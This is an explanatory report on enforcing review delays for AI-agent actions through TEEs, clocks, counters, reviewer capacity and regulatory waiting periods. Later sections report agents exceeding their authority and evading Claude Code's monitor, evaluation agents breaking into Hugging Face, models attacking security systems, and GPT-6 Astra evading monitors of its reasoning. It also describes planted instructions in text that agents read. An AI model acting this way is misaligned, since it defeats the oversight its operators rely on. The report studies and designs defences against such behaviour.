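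| Ledger timestamps | 12 seconds on Ethereum, but about 13 minutes until a block is final; up to two hours on Bitcoin | Ethereum's validators if enough of them collude; on Bitcoin, whoever produces the block, within limits |
| Beacon rounds | 3 seconds on the League of Entropy's quicknet | Enough committee members to meet the threshold |
| Processor counter | Billionths of a second, but it may drift by several seconds in 48 hours | The hypervisor, unless the TEE protects the counter |

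Authentication stops an attacker from forging a time message, but not from delaying it. Suppose a computer sends a request at *T*<sub>1</sub> by its own clock. The server receives it at *T*<sub>2</sub> and replies at *T*<sub>3</sub> by the server's clock, and the reply arrives at *T*<sub>4</sub>. The computer estimates how far its clock is behind as

((*T*<sub>2</sub> − *T*<sub>1</sub>) + (*T*<sub>3</sub> − *T*<sub>4</sub>)) / 2,

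which assumes that both journeys took equally long. If an attacker holds up the request for 10 seconds, *T*<sub>2</sub>, *T*<sub>3</sub> and *T*<sub>4</sub> all increase by 10, and the computer sets its clock 5 seconds fast. A program that rejects any exchange with more than two seconds of travel time limits this error to one second, which is negligible in a 48-hour wait.

A program can guard against a dishonest time server by asking several servers for the time. In Roughtime, a protocol that Google designed, the program includes a random number in its first request and a hash of each signed answer in the next request, which makes the order of the answers provable. If a server gives a time that does not fit that order, the program has signed evidence that one of the servers was wrong.

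A processor counter can measure a wait without a network connection. TDX and newer SEV-SNP processors can prevent the hypervisor from changing the counter. If it runs fast or slow by 50 parts per million, it will be off by 8.6 seconds after 48 hours. The counter resets when the machine restarts, so it cannot measure a wait that spans a restart.

The host can cut the wait short by giving the program an old signed time as the starting time. If it presents last Saturday's signed time when the order arrives on Monday at 9:00, the program calculates that the 48 hours are already over. A nonce in the request for the starting time prevents this. A timestamping service can also sign the order's hash together with the time, which it could not have done before the order existed. A beacon round cannot safely start the wait, because old rounds remain public and contain nothing from the order. It can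 end the wait, because an old time at that point, such as Tuesday's shown on Wednesday, only makes the lock open late.

### What a hostile host controls

The host controls when the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) runs, and the host also carries the program's messages and stores its files. As a result, the program can make a wrong decision even if none of its secrets leak.

Suppose the gate program finds a valid approval at 9:00, but the host pauses it before it sends the payment. The controller withdraws her approval at 10:00. When the host resumes the program at 11:00, it continues where it stopped and pays. The program can reduce this risk by putting an expiry time of 9:05 on the signed payment order, so that the bank refuses it at 11:00. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft that is still in progress and not a standard, proposes a similar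 check at the recipient's end. A TEE or similar protected program would validate the action, and the system where the action takes effect would verify a single-use permission immediately beforehand. A timeout or network failure would count as refusal.

The host can also withhold messages from the program. If the rule is to release the payment unless the controller vetoes it, the host can discard her veto, and the program cannot distinguish this from her silence. Better hardware does not solve this, so the program has to require a message that the host cannot produce, such as a signed approval or a fresh statement from the reviewers' own server that nobody has objected. Discarding messages can then block the payment but not release it.

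A trusted execution environment (TEE) can use sealed storage, which encrypts data with a key that normally only the same program on the same processor can obtain. The host stores the encrypted file and cannot read or alter it, but it can keep an old copy and return that later, which is called a rollback. The old copy still decrypts correctly because the program wrote it.

### A timer restarted from an old saved state

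In this case, the company uses release unless vetoed, and the gate program counts down the remaining hours. The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a server whose administrator wants the forged payment to go through.

| Time | What happens | Saved state |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The order arrives and the countdown starts | No. 11: 48 hours left, no veto |
| Monday, 21:00 | The program saves its progress | No. 12: 36 hours left, no veto |
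| Tuesday, 15:00 | The controller vetoes the payment | No. 13: vetoed |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | The administrator restarts the program with Monday evening's file | No. 12 again |
| Thursday, 4:00 | The countdown ends and the program pays $250,000 | |

A reliable clock does not protect against a rollback. In this example, the rollback made the wait 19 hours longer, because the restarted program did not count the time between Monday at 21:00 and Tuesday at 16:00. The administrator still benefited, because the rollback erased the veto. If the program had stored a fixed deadline and used a reliable clock, it would have paid on Wednesday at 9:00, still with no record of the veto.

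A monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up, can prevent a program from starting from an old saved state. The program numbers each state it saves and advances the counter to match. If the saved file is number 12 but the counter is at 13, the file is old, so the program does not start.

A crash between saving the file and advancing the counter could leave them with different numbers. To allow recovery, the program can write state 13 first, then advance the counter, and confirm the veto to the controller only when both are done. If it restarts with file 13 and counter 12, it can safely advance the counter and continue. The controller should assume her veto has not been recorded until she receives confirmation. These counters tend to be slow, and some wear out, so the program should advance them for important changes, not every second.

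The counter itself may be vulnerable. *Hello Again* (2026) tested protected counters in PC flash memory chips, using physical access and a custom circuit board. It found that some chips leaked the key that authenticates the counter. AMD's use of such counters also had a flaw that was exploitable even if the chip was sound. The researchers used these weaknesses to guess Windows Hello PINs.

The program could avoid depending on a local chip by using outside servers as witnesses. It could store the number and hash of its latest state with four independently controlled servers, and require matching confirmation from three of them both to save and to restart. Any two groups of three share at least two servers, so if only one server is dishonest, every restart involves at least one honest server that recorded the latest save. Each request needs a new nonce, or the host could replay old confirmations.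 The witnesses also prevent the administrator from running two copies of the program, one with the veto and one without, because they would not record two different states under the same number.

### Physical attacks on server TEEs

In 2025 and 2026 researchers defeated server TEEs with interposers, small circuit boards placed between the processor and a memory module.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that TEE.fail works because the processor encrypts identical data at the same memory address in the same way as long as the key stays the same. An observer can therefore compile a dictionary of encrypted values and use it to work out secrets. Chuang and colleagues attacked a server whose security status was fully up to date and recovered a key used to authenticate Intel attestation reports. They could then sign a report for any program, even one running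 outside a TEE. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied its encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte.

The attacks Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with the memory. Battering RAM redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). DDRop makes the memory discard new data, so the processor reads the old data as if it were current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. The attack causes the same rollback problem in working memory instead of saved files, so a counter that checks files cannot detect it.

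| Attack | Products | Access and equipment | What it undermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP with the older DDR4 memory | The motherboard; an interposer for under €50 | Confidentiality, and attestation keys on SGX |
| WireTap, 2025 | SGX with DDR4 | The server, or its parts before delivery | Confidentiality and attestation |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with current DDR5 memory | The server and its software; under $1,000 | Confidentiality on all three; attestation on SGX and TDX |
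| DDRop, 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the server's software; $159 in parts | Integrity of memory; on TDX also confidentiality and attestation |

The figures for Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both that attack and DDRop. The account of WireTap comes from eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks prevented DDRop from reading other customers' virtual machines, but it did not stop an attacker from forging the report of his own machine. Forged reports are particularly dangerous to a delay because the attacker does not need to touch the company's server. He can present his own program as the gate program and ask the key service for the credential.

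Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks are outside the protection they offer. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, pointing to limits it had published in 2021. It recommended the stronger integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel responded to the TEE.fail attack in *TEE.fail* (2025) by repeating that its protection does not cover physical attacks, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Both companies also said that DDRop was outside their protection because it is a physical attack, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

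The makers stated these limits in advance, but Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the server's operator, who has physical access. A company in that position can't rely on the makers' answer for reassurance.

The practical fix is to control where the server is. An ordinary attestation report does not show the server's location, so *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes matching it with a second report, signed by the cloud provider, to confirm that the machine is in the provider's data centre. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only processors on a list of individual units known to be in secure places. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat either side. These measures make attacks harder, but they again require trusting the operator.

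### Attacks from the host's software

A malicious host can sometimes attack trusted hardware without physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP that corrupts internal memory routing through the motherboard firmware, which a cloud provider controls. It let the host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD issued firmware updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack that corrupts the same routing in a different way, with similar effects.

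Updates help only if the key service can tell that a server has installed them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that on AMD's Milan server processors, an attacker who can run code in outdated firmware could extract the root secret behind the attestation keys, then forge a report that the firmware is up to date. In response, a company can refuse reports from that generation of processors.

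The connection to a genuine trusted execution environment (TEE) may also be insecure. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes tests of seven ways to tie an attestation report to an encrypted connection. With all seven, an attacker could still divert the connection so that the customer checked the genuine server but sent data to a compromised one.

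### Which adversaries the hardware still stops

An agent that tries to get around the review delay usually has only software access. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can still stop it from taking the credential early, provided the agent runs on a different machine and can't change the key policy or the server's firmware. The same applies to an outsider who steers the agent with a forged message. Neither should need control of the host, and the company gains little from a TEE if it makes the agent the host's administrator.

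A finance director in a hurry is in much the same position if he cannot edit the policy. An administrator with access to the server room could do more, because he could install an interposer for a few hundred dollars or less. To limit what he gains, the company can put the date in the key service's policy and run that service elsewhere. Even a perfectly forged report would then not get him the credential before Wednesday at 9:00. After that, a forged report could still get him the credential without the controller's approval, so the credential should be valid only for the payment she approved, and the bank should check her signature.

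The hardware does not protect against a reviewer who takes a bribe or approves without reading, because her signature is genuine and the gate program releases the money as designed.

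## What the review needs: attention, time and a suitable length of wait

All the locks described so far can hold the supplier payment until Wednesday, but none of them can verify that the new account number is genuine. A delay prevents a loss only if someone discovers the forgery before the review window ends and has the power to stop the payment.

### How long to wait

A simple model illustrates the trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* the cost of each day of waiting. Let *r* be the rate per day at which reviewers discover a harmful action that is still pending. If *r* is constant, a harmful action has a chance of *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup> of staying undiscovered for *T* days. The expected cost of a wait of *T* days is then

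*pLe*<sup>−*rT*</sup> + *cT*.

Waiting longer makes sense as long as each extra day reduces the expected loss by more than *c*. The reduction per day is *rpLe*<sup>−*rT*</sup>, which shrinks over time because fewer harmful actions remain undiscovered. Setting it equal to *c* gives the best wait:

*T* = (1/*r*) ln(*rpL*/*c*).

This holds if *rpL* is greater than *c*. Otherwise even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

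Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful, each harmful action would cause a loss of $1,000,000, reviewers discover harmful actions at a rate of 0.5 per day, and each day of waiting costs $200. Then *rpL* is $5,000, which is 25 times *c*, and the best wait is ln 25 divided by 0.5, or about 6.4 days. This wait reduces the expected cost from $10,000 to about $1,690, of which $400 is remaining expected losses and $1,290 is waiting costs. With no reviewer, *r* is zero, so waiting adds cost without preventing any losses and the best wait is zero. The table changes only the rate of discovery.

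| Rate of discovery per day | Best wait | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $10,000 |
| 0.05 | 18.3 days | $7,670 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 days | $1,690 |
| 5 | 1.1 days | $260 |

A long wait can therefore be a sign of weak review. At a rate of 0.05, the company waits almost three weeks and still bears more than three quarters of the original cost. Making the reviewers ten times as effective saves far more than any change in the length of the wait.

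A company can estimate its own rate by planting forged orders among the real ones and recording how many the controller finds. Suppose she finds nine in ten within 48 hours, a rate of about 1.15 per day. For the $250,000 payment, with the same *p* and *c*, the best wait is then 2.3 days, with an expected cost of $637. A 48-hour wait has an expected cost of $650, so the exact length hardly matters. If she finds only one in ten, the best wait is zero. The company would then need a better way of checking account numbers, because any delay would cost more than it saved.

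The constant rate is the model's weakest assumption. A controller who has read an order once and approved it will probably not find anything more by leaving it pending another week.

### When requests arrive faster than reviews

A request may spend much of the window waiting for the reviewer to reach it. Suppose one reviewer clears 10 items an hour on average, requests arrive at random, and the time each one needs also varies at random. In the standard queueing model, the average time in hours from a request's arrival to its decision is

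1 / (10 − *a*),

where *a* is the number of arrivals per hour. At 8 arrivals an hour, the average is half an hour. At 9.5 it is two hours, so an increase of less than a fifth in the workload makes the delay four times as long. From 10 arrivals an hour, the backlog has no limit.

Suppose the system approves any request left unanswered for an hour, while the reviewer still works through every request in order. If 8 requests arrive an hour, about 14% take effect before she finishes reviewing them, and at 9.5 an hour, about 61% do.

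A longer timeout only postpones the problem if the reviewer cannot keep up. A 48-hour window contains about 16 working hours. If 12 requests arrive each hour and she can review 10, the backlog grows by 2 an hour. After 80 working hours it reaches 160 requests, which is 16 hours of work. From then on, the bank makes every payment before she reviews it. She could skip the expired requests and review ten out of every twelve in time, but the other two would still go through unread. If the system refuses unanswered requests instead, somebody has to resubmit those two. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager, with blocking as the usual fallback.

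*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double each engineer's output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

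| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically.

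He and colleagues did not find that quality suffered. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had never caught much. But these measures miss faults that surface late, and the data come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices (2026)* reports that developers disagree about how to respond. Some want a person involved at every step, while others regard human review as the bottleneck. The company StrongDM goes furthest and instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

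### Approval by habit

A reviewer who keeps up with the queue may still not be reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are for harmless commands. However, 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

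Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

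The testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have cared less than a controller with $250,000 at stake. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, the decline within sessions is a reason not to ask for approval too often. If a single look catches 13.6% of harmful actions, it lowers the expected loss in the first example only from $10,000 to $8,640. Extending the window does not help once the reviewer has clicked "approve".

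People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. The company should ask the controller once about the whole supplier transaction instead of interrupting her for every lookup and draft. Permission tiers reduce these interruptions by letting low-risk actions through without a prompt.

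### Automated first-pass review

An automated reviewer doesn't tire. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions in two stages. First, a fast filter allows or blocks the action, erring toward blocking. If the filter blocks it, the model reconsiders the action with written reasoning. The second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% in a test on 10,000 real requests by Anthropic's employees, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions.

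In the 52 real cases in the table below, Claude went beyond what an employee had authorized. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created attacks for Anthropic, which used some of them to improve auto mode and did not see the rest. The independent paper *Measuring the Permission Gate* used tasks with a clear goal but an unclear scope. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the paper's numbers.

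| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its authority | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before and after the improvements | 12%, then 7% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in the independent paper | 81% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for that kind of action could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from tasks chosen to be difficult, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. Many of the risky actions in those tasks were file edits that auto mode never sent to the reviewing model, and a company could easily have a similar gap in its own review.

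In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up a pull request had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A payment agent could make the same mistake with an instruction to "sort out this supplier's invoices", which does not authorize a new account number.

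*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can screen out every harmful prompt.

Even an imperfect filter can save a reviewer time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the filter misses 17% of those and blocks 0.4% of the rest. It would send the reviewer about 123 requests, two thirds of them harmful. At ten an hour, the review would take about 12 hours instead of 1,000. The other 17 harmful requests would go through unseen. That may be acceptable for routine edits to code, but every payment to a new account should go to the controller, whatever the filter's result. For those payments, the filter should be able to refuse or raise an alarm, but not to approve.

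Adding a person after the filter may also help less than you would expect from their separate error rates. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, or about 5%. People apparently tended to miss the commands that the software missed. A controller who telephones the supplier uses evidence that the filter doesn't have, so her check is more likely to catch what the filter missed.

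### Waiting periods for software packages

The best data on how quickly people discover harmful material come from software packages, the reusable components that programmers download from public registries such as npm. An attacker who steals a maintainer's login can publish a malicious version of a popular package, and automated tools may install it in thousands of projects within hours. According to *Dependency cooldowns*, malicious versions of the package Nx were available for only four to five hours in August 2025, but the malware stole passwords and keys from thousands of developers. It also tried to use AI tools on their computers to search for more.

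A dependency cooldown is a rule against installing any version of a package until it has been public for a set time. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff argued for such rules in November 2025 after examining ten attacks, eight of which had lasted less than a week.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials and published 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for at most two and a half days where the removal time is known. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. Nobody knows when the registry removed the remaining release.

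People discover most malicious releases very quickly and a few much more slowly, so the first day of waiting stops more attacks than the next six. If the rate of discovery were constant, with half the releases removed in 3.1 hours, more than 99% would be gone within a day, but 5 of the 41 in the sample would have got past a one-day wait. The sample includes only attacks that somebody eventually discovered.

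Seven days has nevertheless become the usual choice. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages. Within ten months of Dependabot introducing a waiting period, 135 of them had adopted it. Of the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days, and few projects set different delays for large and small updates. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with a known reason, and many of these projects were responding to a warning from an automated checker.

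Some waits are not always enforced. Since version 11, the installation tool pnpm has by default waited one day before installing a new release, but Santos-Grueiro notes that it installs one sooner if no older release meets the project's requirements. In recent versions, pnpm enforces the wait strictly if the user sets it explicitly.

Waiting also delays bug fixes and security patches, and *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) doubts that the protection is worth it. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* adds that waiting does nothing about accidental flaws, which can remain in a package for years. In the first example above, the best wait would be zero if not having the update cost the company an expected $5,000 a day.

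Most users of cooldowns therefore need exceptions. The security company Semgrep adopted a one-week wait but lets its developers exempt a package when they need an urgent fix (Semgrep, *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?*, 2026). It also exempts packages written inside the company. Letting the person in a hurry decide is reasonable when the wait is only a sensible default, but it would be a poor rule for the supplier payment.

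### If everyone waits

A cooldown helps only if someone discovers the attack during the wait. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait depend on others to install the malicious version first and suffer the damage. If everyone waited a week, the attack might begin a week later. The forum user quad raised a similar objection in *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*. A reply there disputed it, arguing that security companies scan new releases because finding an attack is good publicity.

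The objection is partly right. Scanners can examine a release as soon as it is public, whether or not anyone installs it, so discovery would not stop if everyone waited. But Datadog concedes that such tools recognize only the signs that somebody has written rules for, and some attacks become apparent only when they do damage. Suppose half the discoveries in the first example came from victims. If everyone waited, the discovery rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 per day, and the best wait would rise from 6.4 to about 10 days. Waiting would still be worthwhile, but less so, because the expected cost would rise from $1,690 to about $2,820.

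The free-rider article proposes holding every release once, at the registry, instead of asking each project to wait. During the hold, scanners and volunteer testers could examine the release, and the registry could publish the differences from the previous version and notify all the maintainers. Notification would be especially useful against stolen credentials, because the real maintainers would know they had not published anything. Debian, a free operating system, already makes new packages wait between two and ten days before they enter its testing version.

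The article applies the same idea to what AI agents read. Agents increasingly download text files that tell them how to do a task, and an attacker can plant malicious instructions in a popular one. The author is building Soapstones, a shared collection of notes like these that agents write for one another. Other agents could not read a note until moderators had checked it for planted instructions and the owner of the agent that wrote it had checked it for leaked secrets.

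The supplier payment doesn't have that many people who might discover a problem, since perhaps three can see the order. The median of 3.1 hours therefore can't be used to estimate how long the controller needs.

### Attacks on the review

An attacker who cannot break the lock may try to make the review fail, for example by flooding the reviewer with requests. To prevent this, the company can limit how many requests each agent or sender may have pending, give changes of bank details their own queue, and refuse any request that goes unanswered. Suppose these limits and an automated filter reduce the requests reaching the controller from 12 an hour to 2.4. Even if the remaining cases are hard enough to halve her pace to five an hour, the average request takes only 23 minutes from arrival to decision.

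Reusing earlier decisions also reduces the load on reviewers, but careless matching could let a forgery through on an old approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow reuse only if the company's rules are the same, the content matches exactly after a fixed procedure standardizes its format, and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. Content with a new account number would not match, so it would go back to the controller.

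An agent's summary can mislead a reviewer who relies on the agent for evidence. In Anthropic's auto mode, the reviewing model sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewing model into approving an action. Adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the reviewing model worse at catching actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

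AWS, by contrast, advises giving human reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, because without them the review becomes a formality. A compromise is to show the controller the order and the original documents first, and the agent's explanation only after she has formed a view. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, written rules determine which evidence she gets for each type of decision, so the agent can't leave out the old account number.

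A forger can create false urgency by exaggerating the cost of waiting. In the supplier payment example, if the controller finds nine in ten forgeries within 48 hours, the best wait falls to zero once each day of delay seems to cost more than about $2,880. A forger could therefore eliminate the wait just by claiming that the supplier will charge $3,000 a day. The company should take the cost from the signed contract and set the length of the wait before it receives any particular request. A real emergency can go through the override.

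### Content that outlasts the window

Some harmful material stays inactive for longer than any wait a company would plausibly choose. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* warns of packages that behave normally until they reach the right environment, and argues that age is a weak substitute for evidence of trustworthiness. Sonatype sells security tools, but the argument does not depend on that.

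Tanaka and colleagues recount how an attacker spent a long time winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, before planting a backdoor in it in 2024. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, a participant observes that a malicious maintainer has an "unbounded window of opportunity". He suspects that such people are far rarer than credential thieves, at a guess one a year against ten compromised packages, but that each can do much more damage.

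The model can include such cases. If reviewers could never discover a fifth of the harmful actions in the first example, the best wait would be about 6 days and the expected cost about $3,600, of which $2,000 would remain however long the company waited. Lengthening the wait in response would be a mistake, because the best wait becomes slightly shorter when there is less to find.

An instruction to an AI agent can lie dormant in the same way, for example if it applies only after a certain date or when a particular invoice arrives. A reviewer who reads it before then may see nothing wrong. Running the agent in a test system with the date set to the future can reveal a trigger that depends on the date alone, but not one that depends on an event the testers did not simulate.

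The company therefore needs protection that continues after the text has passed review. For actions, the gate at the commit point and the single-payment credential provide that protection. The company should also be able to withdraw an instruction from every agent that has stored it. If an agent follows a planted instruction in December and tries to pay a different account, that payment needs its own approval, however long ago the instruction passed its 48-hour review.

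## Waiting periods set by AI developers and governments

A company can also impose the 48-hour wait by contract. Its bank could agree not to pay a supplier's new account until 48 hours after notice of the change, and to bear the loss if it pays sooner. A clerk at the bank could still send the $250,000 on Monday, so the delay holds only if breaking it would cost the bank more than keeping it and someone would notice the early payment. AI developers and governments similarly use policies, contracts and laws to delay the development and release of whole models, including the kind a payment agent runs on.

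### Thirty days for a drug or a merger

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the FDA, the drug regulator. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold. The FDA may also allow an earlier start. The more recent text in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* requires the FDA to tell the applicant in writing when it received the application.

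If the FDA says nothing, the company may therefore test the drug as far as the FDA is concerned. But Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* points out that an institutional review board, a committee that protects the people in a trial, must also explicitly approve the trial. To sell the drug, the company needs the FDA's express approval, so at that stage the drug stays off the market if the FDA says nothing.

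Some companies wanted more protection against holds, and one comment that the FDA answers in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* proposed that most holds take effect only after the applicant had used up all its appeals. The FDA replied that its procedures had to suit reviewers with little time, since a study may start after 30 days. If appeals had to come first, a hold would often take effect after the trial had begun.

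Large mergers have a similar waiting period. The companies notify the FTC, a competition regulator, and the Department of Justice, then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy. Either agency can extend the wait by asking for more information. If neither acts, the companies may merge. The agencies can end the wait early if they see no competition problem, but the law requires them to publish a notice each time (Federal Register, 2026). The FTC's list of these notices has more than 27,000 entries. An AI company could adopt the same safeguard with little effort by publishing a record each time it overrides its own waiting period.

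| | Wait | If the reviewer says nothing | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests of a drug on people | 30 days | The trial may begin, if the review board has approved it | The FDA, by its own order |
| Large merger | 30 days, or 15 in some cases | The companies may merge | A court, at an agency's request |
| Sale of a new drug | Until approval | The company may not sell it | The FDA, by withholding approval |

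Letting a merger proceed if the agencies haven't objected by the end of the waiting period is reasonable, because most mergers are harmless and the agencies can still sue later. The same rule is harder to defend for an AI model whose weights will be public after release, since no court can recall the copies.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates the dangers of its models under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. If OpenAI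 had waited for proof, this work would have continued under the old controls during the evaluations.

OpenAI had already stopped other work in July, after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped research-cluster runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then examined each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The pause on its largest planned run lasted longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

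Release depended on meeting a set of security requirements, so waiting alone was not enough. But there was no minimum time for review, and OpenAI both wrote the requirements and decided when a workload met them.

OpenAI's monitoring rules set a much shorter time limit. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The activity may continue in the meantime, and an agent can do a lot in half an hour. The pause also depends on people following the instruction. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

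On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. General release began two days later, without the most advanced cybersecurity functions. A small group of testers would get those first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. Astra also had to pass alignment evaluations and undergo a period of restricted use within OpenAI before more employees could use it as a coding agent, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

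OpenAI published evidence for and against its decision to release Astra. It built tests from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. In the tests that simulated the original conditions, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. A week after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. An outside reviewer might have treated the weaker monitoring as a reason to wait, but OpenAI's announcements name no outsider whose consent it needed.

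### Mythos, Argon and GPT-6.1

Anthropic had restricted a model in the same way in April, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that these were trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and that Anthropic had added another 150. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), gives 150 as the total, so the number with access is uncertain.

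Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all reserve their most capable cybersecurity versions for vetted users. It concludes that the developers deliberately sell ordinary companies models that are a step behind the ones they have themselves.

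OpenAI went further with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It dropped its plan to release the model in October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

| Model | What the developer withheld | Reviewer | What released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Some internal work from 7 August; advanced cybersecurity functions after the release | OpenAI, which also promised tests by government agencies and safety organizations | OpenAI's finding that its requirements were met; for the advanced functions, admission as a tester or to Daybreak Blue |
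| Mythos Preview | The whole model, except from selected partners | Anthropic | Admission to Project Glasswing |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General access at launch | Google | Google's decision to widen access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release planned for October | OpenAI | Nothing by early October |

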